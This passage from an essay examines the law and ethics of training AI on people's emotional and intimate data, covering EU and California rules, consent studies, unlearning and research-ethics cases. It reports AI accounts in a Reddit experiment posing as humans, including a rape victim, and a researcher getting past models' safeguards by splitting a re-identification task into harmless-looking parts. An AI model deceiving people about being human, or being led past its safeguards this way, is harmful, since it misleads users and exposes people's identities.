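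The legislators gave two reasons for the ban in recital 44. They doubted that such systems work, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they noted that workers and students have little power to resist them. The ban has no exception for consent, so it applies even if an employee agrees to have her mood read. By contrast, the EU's 2026 ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people does not apply if the person shown has explicitly agreed.

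The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include home offices, volunteers and job applicants. A call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices, but it may track its customers' anger, for instance to help staff cope with difficult calls. A supermarket may not use cameras to check whether its cashiers are happy, but it may use them to spot a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, provided it has safeguards and does not track its staff.

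The rules for education are similar. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but it may not use the same software to detect anxiety. Someone learning Spanish at home can use an app that reads emotions, but a school cannot require its pupils to use it.

The Commission also allows a few uses that the ban does not mention. A call centre may let employees practise with emotion recognition if personnel managers never see the results and the results cannot affect anyone's job. Drama students may use it in role-play if the results do not affect their marks.

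It interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Systems used in treatment must be certified medical devices, and an employer may not monitor staff for burnout or depression on health grounds. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer could measure the stress of someone handling dangerous chemicals, but could not use the readings to judge that person's performance.

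The Commission adds that data collected under these exceptions may not be used for any other purpose. On a plain reading, a supplier could not train its next commercial model on the chemical worker's stress readings. This is the guidelines' clearest limit on training, though it covers only a small amount of data.

It is less certain whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions them, but Article 5(1)(f) refers only to emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that analyzes an employee's face in meetings to predict whether she will resign. The Commission's guidelines and the Dutch data protection authority both treat the ban as covering intentions, but the EU's highest court has not settled the question.

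### Customers, patients and passers-by

Outside work and education, the Act classifies emotion recognition systems as "high-risk" under Annex III, so they are legal but subject to conditions. Suppliers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Under Article 10, they must also examine how the training data was collected and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. For example, a supplier that trained its system on recordings from a counselling service would have to address the purpose for which they were originally collected.

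Companies do not have to meet these conditions yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A shop could buy an emotion-reading camera before December 2027 and keep using it without meeting the conditions. The regulation did not change the ban on reading emotions at work and in education.

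Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it, though it does not require their agreement. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the postponement does not affect the Act's transparency duties. People need not be told when the law permits the system to be used to detect or investigate crime, an exception that Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* highlighted in 2024.

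A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(g), applies everywhere and forbids using biometric data to sort individuals by political opinion, religious belief or sexual orientation. The ban covers guessing how a woman votes from her face, but not from her chats. It also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, a common step in preparing training data.

### Recording emotions only to train a model

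A firm might film volunteers watching short videos, ask them after each one what they felt, and train a model to predict their answers from their faces. Article 2(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development that take place before an AI system goes on the market or into service, so the AI Act places no duties on the firm while it is only recording and training. Other EU law still applies, so the firm needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

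The AI Act starts to apply when the model leaves the laboratory. Testing it on shoppers in a real shop is not exempt. If the firm sells it to shops, the high-risk conditions will apply once they take effect. The firm is not allowed to sell it for monitoring employees. The same recordings can therefore end up in a legal or an illegal product, but the volunteers' position under the Act when they are filmed is the same either way.

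The answer may change if the firm buys an existing emotion recognition tool to label the films. That tool is already on the market, so the exemption for the firm's own unfinished model arguably does not cover it. If so, the firm must tell the people it films about the tool and cannot use it on its own employees. The Act does not address this case directly.

A developer could also train a voice assistant on how pleased its users sound. Software that scores their tone during real conversations is probably an emotion recognition system, so the developer would have to tell users about the scoring. This applies even if the developer builds the software in-house, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. The finished assistant would only have learned to give answers that please people, so it would not be an emotion recognition system unless it also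 read their feelings.

The exclusion for obvious expressions could let the developer avoid even the duty to inform. In the experiment by Jaques and colleagues described earlier, a model learned to draw sketches that made people look more pleased. A company doing something similar could claim that it only counts smiles, as the broadcaster does, without inferring happiness. That argument would be weak if the company chose smiles as a sign that people liked the answer, but a regulator would have to establish that this was the reason.

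The Act also does not stop a company from collecting images of faces for training. Article 5(1)(e) bans the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases. The Commission says this ban does not cover databases used only to train or test models, without identifying people, or collections of voice samples. The GDPR may still forbid this collection.

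Article 4a of the Act, which the Digital Omnibus on AI added, also lets developers process sensitive "special category" data to find and correct harmful bias if no other data would do. For example, a developer could use health data to check whether its emotion classifier makes more mistakes about people with depression. It would have to restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it had corrected the bias. Article 4a does not permit training on health data to improve the product in general.

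### California's rule for employers

California has since adopted a workplace rule that does not make the EU's distinction between words and bodies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict their emotional state, or to collect neural data.

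The law defines a surveillance tool as almost anything, other than direct observation by a person, that collects employees' data, including their "communications". The data need not be biometric. An employer that runs software over staff emails to find unhappy employees would appear to break the law. California's definition of neural data, as in its consumer privacy act, still excludes information inferred from other sources, but the separate rule on emotional states covers much of what that definition leaves out.

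The rule on neural data could also cover collecting training data, because it forbids collection for any purpose. A Californian startup that used an AI-equipped headset to record its own employees' brain signals for a thought-to-text model might break the law even if it never inferred an emotion. The rule has no exception for research or for employees who agree. Courts may read it less literally, since the legislature was concerned with monitoring.

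Earlier versions of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), were much broader and would also have stopped employers from inferring workers' religious beliefs or disabilities. The Senate Appropriations Committee removed a provision letting employees sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* notes that the penalties could add up if each employee or each use counts as a separate violation.

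The Act's safety clause is also unclear. It could mean that employers may read emotions when safety requires it, or only that they may keep using other surveillance tools for safety. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg takes the narrower view.

| Practice | EU AI Act | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer infers staff's moods from their voices | Banned | Banned |
| Employer infers staff's moods from their emails | Outside the ban | Apparently banned |
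| Employer collects staff's brain signals only to train a model | Outside the ban if nobody uses AI to infer emotions | Banned if the tool uses AI |
| Shop infers customers' moods from their faces | Allowed with notice; high-risk conditions from December 2027 | Not covered |
| School scores pupils' attention from their faces | Banned | Not covered |

### Objections, and the GDPR as a reply

The EU AI Act's distinction between inferring emotions from text and inferring them from biometric data, such as voice, is hard to defend on the Act's own reasons. If emotion recognition is suspect because people express feelings in different ways, the same concern applies to writing, where readers often disagree with writers about what the writers felt. An employee is also no more able to refuse software that infers her mood from her emails than software that infers it from her calls. A worker who must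 write emails all day has not chosen to report her mood to her manager, even if she chooses her words and does not choose her tone of voice.

Such software can still be high-risk under the employment heading of the Act's Annex III if it monitors and evaluates workers, whatever data it uses. It would then have to meet conditions from December 2027, whereas inferring the same worker's emotions from their face is already illegal.

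Critics also object to what the Act allows. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that the technology lacks scientific support and violates fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities had called for a general ban, with exceptions for well-defined uses such as health or research. The usual defence is that a shopper can walk out more easily than an employee can. That explains why the rules are stricter for employers, but it does not help a customer whom a supermarket's camera has wrongly marked as a likely robber.

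Defenders of the Act can answer that the GDPR fills its gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under other laws. The best example is a 2022 case against Budapest Bank, which used AI to analyse emotions in recorded phone calls. Hungary's data protection authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and held that it had to weigh its employees' interests separately because they were in a subordinate position. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so the same reasoning could apply to written messages.

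If the woman in the invented example typed her message about the antidepressants, her marriage and the vote into a chatbot, and a classifier labeled her as emotionally dependent, the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition would not apply, because the classifier used only her words. The GDPR would apply, though it may protect a label inferred from the remark about her husband less strictly than one inferred from the antidepressants.

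If she speaks the same sentence aloud and software scores the sadness in her voice, the company must also tell her it is doing so, and from December 2027 the high-risk conditions may apply. These extra protections cover only the analysis of her tone, not any analysis of a transcript of what she said about her husband.

If an employee types a message into her employer's assistant and the employer's software infers that she is unhappy, the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work does not apply. A regulator could use the GDPR to stop the employer, as in Hungary, but it would first have to learn of the practice and weigh the interests involved. An employer in California would face an outright ban. The AI Act's ban does not stop the company from training its next model on the words themselves in any of these situations, so preventing that is left to the GDPR alone.

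One rule in the AI Act applies regardless of how a company learned about someone's mind. Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, which is rating people over a period of time by their behaviour or their known or inferred personality, and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. One of the Commission's examples is an insurer that uses unrelated information from a customer's bank to set the price of life insurance. An insurer that raised the woman's premium because months of chats suggested she was unstable would be doing something very similar. Her single message would probably not be enough, because the ban covers only assessments made over time.

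## Can people give meaningful consent to this use?

In the EU, a company that wants to train AI on what people tell its companion app about their health or sex lives will realistically need their explicit consent. Yuste and Goering, Shaheed, and UNESCO also rely on consent, at least in part, to protect brain data.

Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific, freely given and open to withdrawal. The person must also actively express it, so a setting that is on by default does not count. Studies of chatbot users suggest that few agreements to train on intimate chats would meet all these conditions. Better wording in consent requests would fix only some of the problems.

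### What users know

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support. Seven wrongly believed that health-privacy rules such as HIPAA protected these conversations. One of them had signed confidentiality forms with therapists and assumed that the ChatGPT terms she had accepted contained something similar. Seventeen of the 21 had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they wrote, and thirteen had never read a privacy policy.

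Some also thought that their feelings were of little value to anyone else. One man told a chatbot about worries over his weight that he did not want to burden his wife with, but he worried about hackers mainly if they could get things like his credit card. Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" for this tendency to take the exposure of emotions less seriously than that of bank details.

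Twenty-one interviews cannot show how common these beliefs are, but a larger British survey had similar results. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Most did not know that companies could train on their data or that they could opt out.

Even people with a technical background may not think about opting out of AI training while they are busy. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten computer science students did everyday tasks, such as searching a housing contract, on a copy of ChatGPT. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about privacy. The training opt-out was in the settings menu, as in the real product, and nobody looked for it in the first session.

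In the second session, a panel with a shortcut to the opt-out appeared whenever a student tried to send personal details such as a social security number. Four students then opted out of training. Another said she would opt out, but left training on after reading a description modelled on ChatGPT's own. The students were working with documents that were not their own, so they had less reason to be careful than someone writing about her marriage.

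Such prompts can make people think more about what they send to chatbots. Seven participants reported this effect after using a privacy panel in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues. But the panel flagged names, addresses and numbers, and ignored health details. Only one student looked for sensitive information that it had missed. Such a panel would not flag the woman's message in the invented example.

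### What nobody can tell them

Even a user who reads every policy won't know what later software will infer from her words, and neither will the company. Sehgal and colleagues' word counts from ChatGPT histories revealed little about which users were depressed. A better method might reveal much more from the same histories, but no company could have described that method to users when they were typing. A notice could warn that software may one day infer almost anything about a person, but such a broad warning would not help her decide whether to consent.

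Patients also agree to operations without guaranteed results, but a surgeon can tell them how often known complications occur. Nobody has such figures for a model that does not exist yet.

A company could avoid this problem by asking for consent to a list of uses instead of trying to predict consequences. It could promise, for example, to train a chatbot on her messages but never to estimate her mood from them. She could understand that promise and hold the company to it. The promise would protect her less if the company went bankrupt and sold its stored chats, as may happen with Character.ai.

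### One agreement for many purposes

Consent must also be specific, and a company with several purposes should let people agree to each one separately. In 2013, the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. "Improving our models" is little more precise, since the same general model may later write advertisements, tutor children and talk with people who are in despair. By contrast, a request to use one conversation to train a classifier that detects suicidal planning would be specific.

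People's own use of a chatbot also changes over time. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks, such as work or school assignments, and gradually moved to personal matters, often without noticing. If they accepted a company's terms at the beginning, they did so before they started sharing personal matters.

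Nine of the 21 people whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to notice when a conversation turned to mental health and offer privacy options then. That would be a more useful time to ask for consent, but before a user had agreed to anything, the company would have to run software that judges whether they are in distress.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of a use of chatbot conversations matter to people. The survey asked 300 people to judge 30 short scenarios each, in which someone had received a user's conversations. The scenarios varied at random in seven ways, including who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether anyone had asked the user's permission or told them.

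People rated sharing a user's chats about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale of appropriateness when nobody had told the user than when somebody had asked for consent in advance. Leaving in identifying details lowered the rating by about 2 points, and failing to anonymise the chats lowered it by about 1.4. The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference, and people rated sharing for "training future AI models" about the same as sharing for research on AI's risks to society.

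Tran and colleagues conclude that being asked in advance matters a great deal to users, but in their figures consent only slightly reduced objections to sharing. Telling people about the collection without asking them scored almost as well as asking first. Even the best procedure, with consent, anonymisation and no identifying details, produced an estimated rating of only about 41 for sharing with a hospital. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people who rate thirty of them in a row may stop noticing differences in purpose.

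The same participants were unwilling to let chatbots see their search history, email or devices, either for more personal answers or for a subscription worth $200 a month. They were willing to share their chat history for either benefit, with average scores just above 60 out of 100, but the average fell to 27 when the benefit was more popular social media posts. Someone who lets a chatbot remember her troubles to get better answers may therefore not accept other uses of the same chats, such as training.

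### Whether they are free to refuse

Consent is free only if a person can refuse without losing out. Participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues often had few alternatives to chatbots. Some could not afford therapy, one had lost access to it after moving to the United States, and others did not want to burden their friends. They kept using chatbots despite knowing about risks such as dependence and exposure. Those who knew more about data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful. One participant reasoned that if the company was going to use her data regardless, she might as well get some benefit.

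Vecchione and colleagues infer that these users lack options, which better disclosure cannot supply. They still recommend that companies train on sensitive emotional data only with upfront, revocable consent. The two positions are compatible if users get the same chatbot whether or not they agree to training. A lonely person may have no real choice about using the chatbot, but she can then still choose freely about training. If a company offered a better or cheaper chatbot to people who agreed, their need for support would also pressure them to agree.

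A chatbot that seems to care also affects consent by changing how much people say after they have agreed. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. Almost all said the empathy was simulated, and almost all said they shared more when they perceived it. One man thought he could tell ChatGPT more because it had no real empathy, so he would not feel embarrassed. Most took no steps to protect their privacy, and a few assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would look after their data better. Reminding people that they are talking to a machine might therefore not make them more guarded.

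Privacy settings meant to protect users may also increase the amount of intimate material a company collects. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support to rate controls such as deleting a conversation or opting out of training. About a third said these controls, especially deletion, would help them be more honest. About a third doubted the controls would work as promised, and forty people said both. Earlier research found that giving people more control can lead them to disclose more, which can leave them at greater risk.

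Distress makes any request harder to consider. One participant in that survey wrote that logging in takes more energy "when you're depressed". Reading a consent form takes more energy than logging in. A company that asks for consent during a crisis is asking someone who wants help immediately, but if it asks at sign-up, the person has to decide about a conversation that has not happened yet.

European data protection authorities consider that workers can rarely consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. With OpenAI's business accounts, the employer can opt in to training, so workers may never be asked. If the employer does opt in, its decision also covers anything an employee has told the chatbot, including about her panic attacks.

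Under the GDPR, children cannot consent to most online services on their own until they are 16, or as young as 13 in some countries, and below that age a parent must agree. This works reasonably well for a game, but a teenager may talk to a chatbot about the parent. The parent would then be agreeing to the use of conversations that the teenager would not want them to see. In the United States, the Trump administration's National AI Policy Framework of March 2026 also relies on parents to manage their children's account controls. Kwesi and colleagues object that many of the adults they surveyed did not understand the controls.

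### Taking it back

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful, but the company must stop using the data and normally delete them, unless it has another legal basis for keeping them.

Deleting a chat removes the stored copy but does not change a model already trained on it. Each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so to remove the effect of the woman's message, the company would have to know how every later step would have gone without it. The only certain way to find out is to repeat the training without the message, which is far too expensive to do for every request.

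Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some data from a trained model without repeating all the training. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a way to prepare for people withdrawing their data. A developer might split the training data into twenty parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. If someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used her data. This removes her data's influence reliably, because the new model has never processed it. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, so the method suits a small classifier better than a chatbot, which needs a very large amount of text.

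Developers of large language models mostly have to use approximate unlearning methods. They train the finished model a little further, penalising it for producing the unwanted text while trying to preserve its other abilities. This can stop a model from repeating a passage, but it does not prove that the information is gone. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models after this kind of unlearning and found that the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers stored the weights with less precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.

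Unlearning also requires the text that the model is supposed to forget. Separating de-identified chats from users' accounts, as OpenAI does, protects the woman from being recognised, but it may also leave the company unable to find her message when she withdraws.

When a model learns something from thousands of people's data together, no method can remove one person's share of it. If one of the Ash users whose chats trained Slingshot AI's depression model withdrew, even perfect unlearning would leave the model about as good at estimating strangers' depression scores. Withdrawal works best for the individual before training starts.

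Users seem to feel better protected by deleting their messages than by opting out of training, even though an opt-out can keep a message out of a model and deletion may come too late. In the survey by Kwesi and colleagues, the options to delete a conversation or an account were among the most reassuring of nine controls, and the training opt-out made people feel least protected. Only 14% of those who rated the opt-out had ever used it in emotional conversations, compared with 46% for deleting a conversation. The opt-out may have rated badly because it alerted people to the training. The survey compared the controls with one another, so it does not show that an opt-out is worse than having no control.

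### The husband

The husband in the invented message has not agreed to anything, and his wife's consent covers only her own data. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) notes that people may reveal details about friends and relatives to chatbots without those friends and relatives knowing, a problem that researchers call interdependent privacy.

Users cannot be relied on to protect other people's privacy. One student in the study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues was more careful with her own contact details than with someone else's, and admitted this was "not good".

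The company could not easily ask the husband either. It would have to identify him from his wife's confession and, to ask honestly, tell him what the confession was about. The GDPR generally requires companies to inform people whose data they obtain from somebody else, except where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that trains on millions of chats would almost certainly rely on that exception.

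The marriage is also hers to describe, so she should not need his permission to talk about him. But that does not justify training on what she said without giving him a say, because she can get an answer whether or not her words are used for training.

### Would rules be paternalistic?

In a 2013 *Harvard Law Review* article, Daniel Solove used the term "privacy self-management" for laws that tell people how their data is used and leave them to weigh the costs and benefits. He argued that consent under such laws fails partly because people do not read notices, misunderstand them, or are swayed by how a choice is framed.

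Solove also argued that self-management would fail even a well-informed and perfectly rational person. Too many organisations hold data about her for her to manage each relationship separately. Harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed harmless when she shared them, and she cannot predict the harm from uses nobody has thought of yet.

Solove did not conclude that the law should abandon consent. He saw a dilemma, because legislators who decide for people which uses of their data are acceptable take away choices that some people want to make. Five of the 21 people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed shared their troubles freely, partly in the hope of improving AI or helping others. A ban on training with such conversations would take that choice away from them.

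Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, give further reason not to treat vulnerable users as incapable. They interviewed 20 people in Britain who had mental health conditions and used chatbots for support. The participants turned to chatbots for everyday worries or loneliness, considered them inadequate for crises and trauma, and often took their own steps to protect their privacy. Their experience of therapy had shown them the limits of chatbots, but it could not have taught them what a company might do with their words. Purohit and Heuer ask whether companies and regulators should bear more of the responsibility.

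The paternalism objection applies only to rules that restrict people for their own good. A rule that protects the husband, or strangers whom a trained model will later assess, restricts people for the sake of others. A rule that forbids training unless the user opts in isn't paternalistic either, since anyone who wants to help still can. A complete ban would be harder to defend, because its supporters would have to show that training on volunteers' confessions harms other people, or that no company could explain the request well enough for a volunteer to understand it.

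## What would research ethics require?

Researchers who study people have long worked under rules that require more than consent. A psychologist at an American university who wanted to test whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it would also need a committee's approval before starting, and the committee could refuse even if every volunteer was willing. Training AI on intimate chats raises many of the same problems, but few of the companies that do it have to follow these rules.

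### The principles

The American rules grew partly out of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed the course of syphilis in poor black men and kept effective treatment from them to avoid interrupting the project. In 1979 a national commission published the Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services reproduces in *Read the Belmont Report*. The report names three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing the remaining risks against the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

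Respect for persons normally requires consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It suggested that a research volunteer should be told more than a patient, since the patient needs the treatment and the volunteer can simply decline. The woman in the invented example is like the volunteer when a company trains on her message, because the training does not help answer it. Researchers must also make sure that people have understood, if necessary by testing them. Most of the chatbot users whom Grosse and Ebert surveyed did not know that companies could train on their data, so accepting a company's terms would not meet this standard.

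The commission warned that it is unjust to choose research subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate. It recalled that poor hospital patients once bore most of the burdens of research while private patients got most of the improved care. The operator of a companion app can answer this objection if it uses lonely users' chats to train a model that serves lonely people better, but not if it uses them mainly to build a product for other people.

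### The Common Rule

The Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share, turns these principles into requirements. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the version that took effect that year. A study needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) unless it is exempt. The board has at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no tie to the institution.

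The Common Rule protects any living person about whom a researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information". Private information includes what people have provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. Both a chat about a marriage and a brain scan fit this definition. Because the rule covers information that a researcher "generates", it also covers labels that software infers, such as "emotionally dependent". None of the American neural-data laws treats disclosed, inferred and measured mental states so evenly.

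The husband may count as a research subject too, because the message is about him. In 2000, federal officials criticised Virginia Commonwealth University after a man complained that a study of twins had asked his daughter about his health.

### Why most training falls outside

The Common Rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) explained that a private company spending its own money is not subject to the rule, although many universities apply it to all their research on people. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that trains on chats can argue that its work falls outside this definition because it only wants to improve its product.

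Even a federally funded laboratory could often train on chats without asking users for consent. The Common Rule exempts secondary research, which reuses data collected for another purpose, if the data are publicly available. It also exempts secondary research if the researcher records the data so that nobody can readily tell whose they are, doesn't contact the people and doesn't try to identify them. Once someone had separated the invented message from the woman's account, a university could probably use it under this second exemption. In such cases, the research rules require little more than chatbot companies already promise.

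The rules require much more if the data stay identifiable. Researchers may then ask for broad consent, a single agreement to a range of future studies. They must describe the kinds of research clearly enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow, and say who might receive the data and for how long. Unless they plan to tell people about each study, they must also warn them that they will not hear about particular studies and might have refused some of them. None of the chatbot terms described earlier contain a warning this frank. If someone refuses broad consent, the board cannot later waive the need for consent. A company that followed this rule could not train on that person's identifiable chats just because its safety system had flagged them.

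The Common Rule also has a gap, because it tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A board that followed this literally could consider whether a model might leak the woman's words, but probably not what the model might later infer about strangers. It also could not consider Yuste and Goering's worry about people who refused to share their data.

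The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016) covers identifiable health data kept for many, possibly indefinite, uses. Under the declaration, consent to such storage is valid only if people know, among other things, the risks, the rules of access, how the database is governed and whether anyone will use it commercially. They may withdraw identifiable data from future use at any time. An independent ethics committee must approve both the database and its uses, and check whether the original consent is sufficient for each planned use. Governance must also provide for a change of owner.

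The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei addresses mainly physicians and only encourages others to follow it. A psychiatrist who pooled patients' chats would have a professional duty to respect it, but a chatbot company would not. Its influence is growing, however, and the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the association's main code for medical research, refers to it for the first time, according to Espí (2025), in *Ethics in Data-driven Research*. The association's *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026) reports that the Declaration of Taipei is now being revised, partly because of AI, and that the third open expert meeting took place in June 2026.

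### Four cases

In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds for a week, showing some fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes how people who saw less negativity wrote slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, while those who saw less positivity did the opposite. The differences were at most about one word in a thousand.

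Facebook did not ask users to consent to its emotional contagion experiment. The 2014 paper reporting it treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but Forbes reported that Facebook added "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. Facebook's academic partners did not need a review because they received only anonymised data. After an outcry, Facebook and the lead author apologised, and the journal published an expression of concern. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) note in *Unexpected expectations* that the reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

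Crisis Text Line, an American charity, offers support by text message to people in distress, including some who are suicidal. It shared conversations, with identifying details removed, with Loris, a company it had set up that sold software for customer-service staff. It did not experiment on users. People who texted the line received a link to terms disclosing that their conversations might be shared. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and within days the charity stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete what it had.

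Crisis Text Line's case is the closest of the four to AI training, and it shows how little de-identification and a link to the terms can justify. Someone texting a crisis line is in no state to study a privacy policy. The arrangement also fits the pattern that worried the Belmont commission, since people in despair supplied the data for a product that helps companies deal with annoyed customers.

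Koko, an online service where strangers give each other emotional support, let its volunteers use GPT-3 to draft replies. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced that about 4,000 people had received such help. Recipients rated the messages written with AI more highly than those people wrote alone, but Morris said the effect disappeared once they learned that a machine had helped. Koko had already removed the feature. Critics asked whether the recipients had consented, and Morris replied that volunteers had chosen to use the tool and that everyone knew about it while it was running. This reply is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement, which implies that recipients did not know at first.

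Developers train reward models on ratings like those in Koko's test. A person's rating of a comforting message may mean that she felt understood by somebody. If she is wrong about who wrote the message, her rating records a feeling that depended on the mistake, and her agreement to share ratings does not cover recording such a feeling.

Researchers at the University of Zurich obtained an ethics committee's opinion on an experiment in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. The accounts posed as people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In one version of the experiment, a second model first inferred the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their Reddit posts. The researchers falsely told that model in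 its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

The forum's members had agreed to argue with strangers, under rules that banned undisclosed AI comments. The team told the moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results. According to the university, the committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its opinion was not binding.

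The Common Rule exempts researchers who only collect public Reddit posts, but not those who interact with the writers. It did not apply in Switzerland, but if it had, the Zurich researchers' comments would have made their study non-exempt. A company that trains a persuasive chatbot on the same arguments is only collecting posts, even if the chatbot later interacts with millions of people. Public anger in the Facebook, Koko and Zurich cases was about what someone did to people, so these cases support rules on experiments more strongly than rules on training.

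### Interviews that people agreed to publish

In December 2025 Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people at scale. By then it had asked 1,250 professionals how they used AI at work and how they felt about it. They included 1,000 people from a wide range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic published the transcripts with the participants' consent so that other researchers could study them. Some of the content was delicate. For example, 69% of the people in the group of 1,000 mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work.

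On its face, this procedure was much better than anything in the chatbot terms. People knew they were taking part in research, what it was about, and that strangers would read their answers. The transcripts did not include their names.

In January 2026 Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, examined 24 of the scientists' interviews using widely available language models that could search the web. The models linked six of them to specific scientific publications, which revealed the publications' authors and, in some cases, exactly who had given the interview. Li needed only a few ordinary prompts, and got around the models' safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. She reported her findings to Anthropic.

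The rate of six in 24 can't be applied to all 1,250 people, because scientists describe unusual projects and then publish papers about them, which gives a search program something to match. An office worker who talks about spreadsheets gives it less. But search programs will get better at identifying people from the same transcripts. Anyone may have downloaded a copy, so a participant who changes her mind cannot take her interview back.

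The participants had consented to publication, but they probably expected that readers would not know who they were. This risk was knowable at the time, unlike inferences by future software, because Li used tools that existed when Anthropic released the data. Anthropic could have run the same test first, then removed the risky interviews or told those participants about the risk. The Common Rule requires researchers to tell participants about reasonably foreseeable risks and how far identifying records will be kept confidential. After Li's paper, it would be hard to call this risk unforeseeable.

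Her result also weakens the exemption for data from people who cannot "readily" be identified. An interview that took a determined investigator several days to trace in 2018 may now take only a few prompts. The 2018 rule anticipated this problem by requiring agencies to reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, with help from re-identification experts.

Letting people check their words before release is a partial remedy. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some could then edit their transcripts freely, others got suggestions from an AI that flagged identifying details, and a third group could not edit. The AI's suggestions, such as replacing "18 years old" with "young adult", reduced identifying information without making the answers noticeably less useful. Free editing was less reliable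 because people sometimes added new personal details. The groups felt similarly in control of their privacy, so people's sense of control did not reliably indicate how much they had protected themselves.

A tool that removes identifying details works best on names, places, times and employers. A scientist's account of her own experiment could still identify her with these removed, and to stay anonymous she might have to cut the part that made the interview worth publishing.

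### Brain recordings from hospitals

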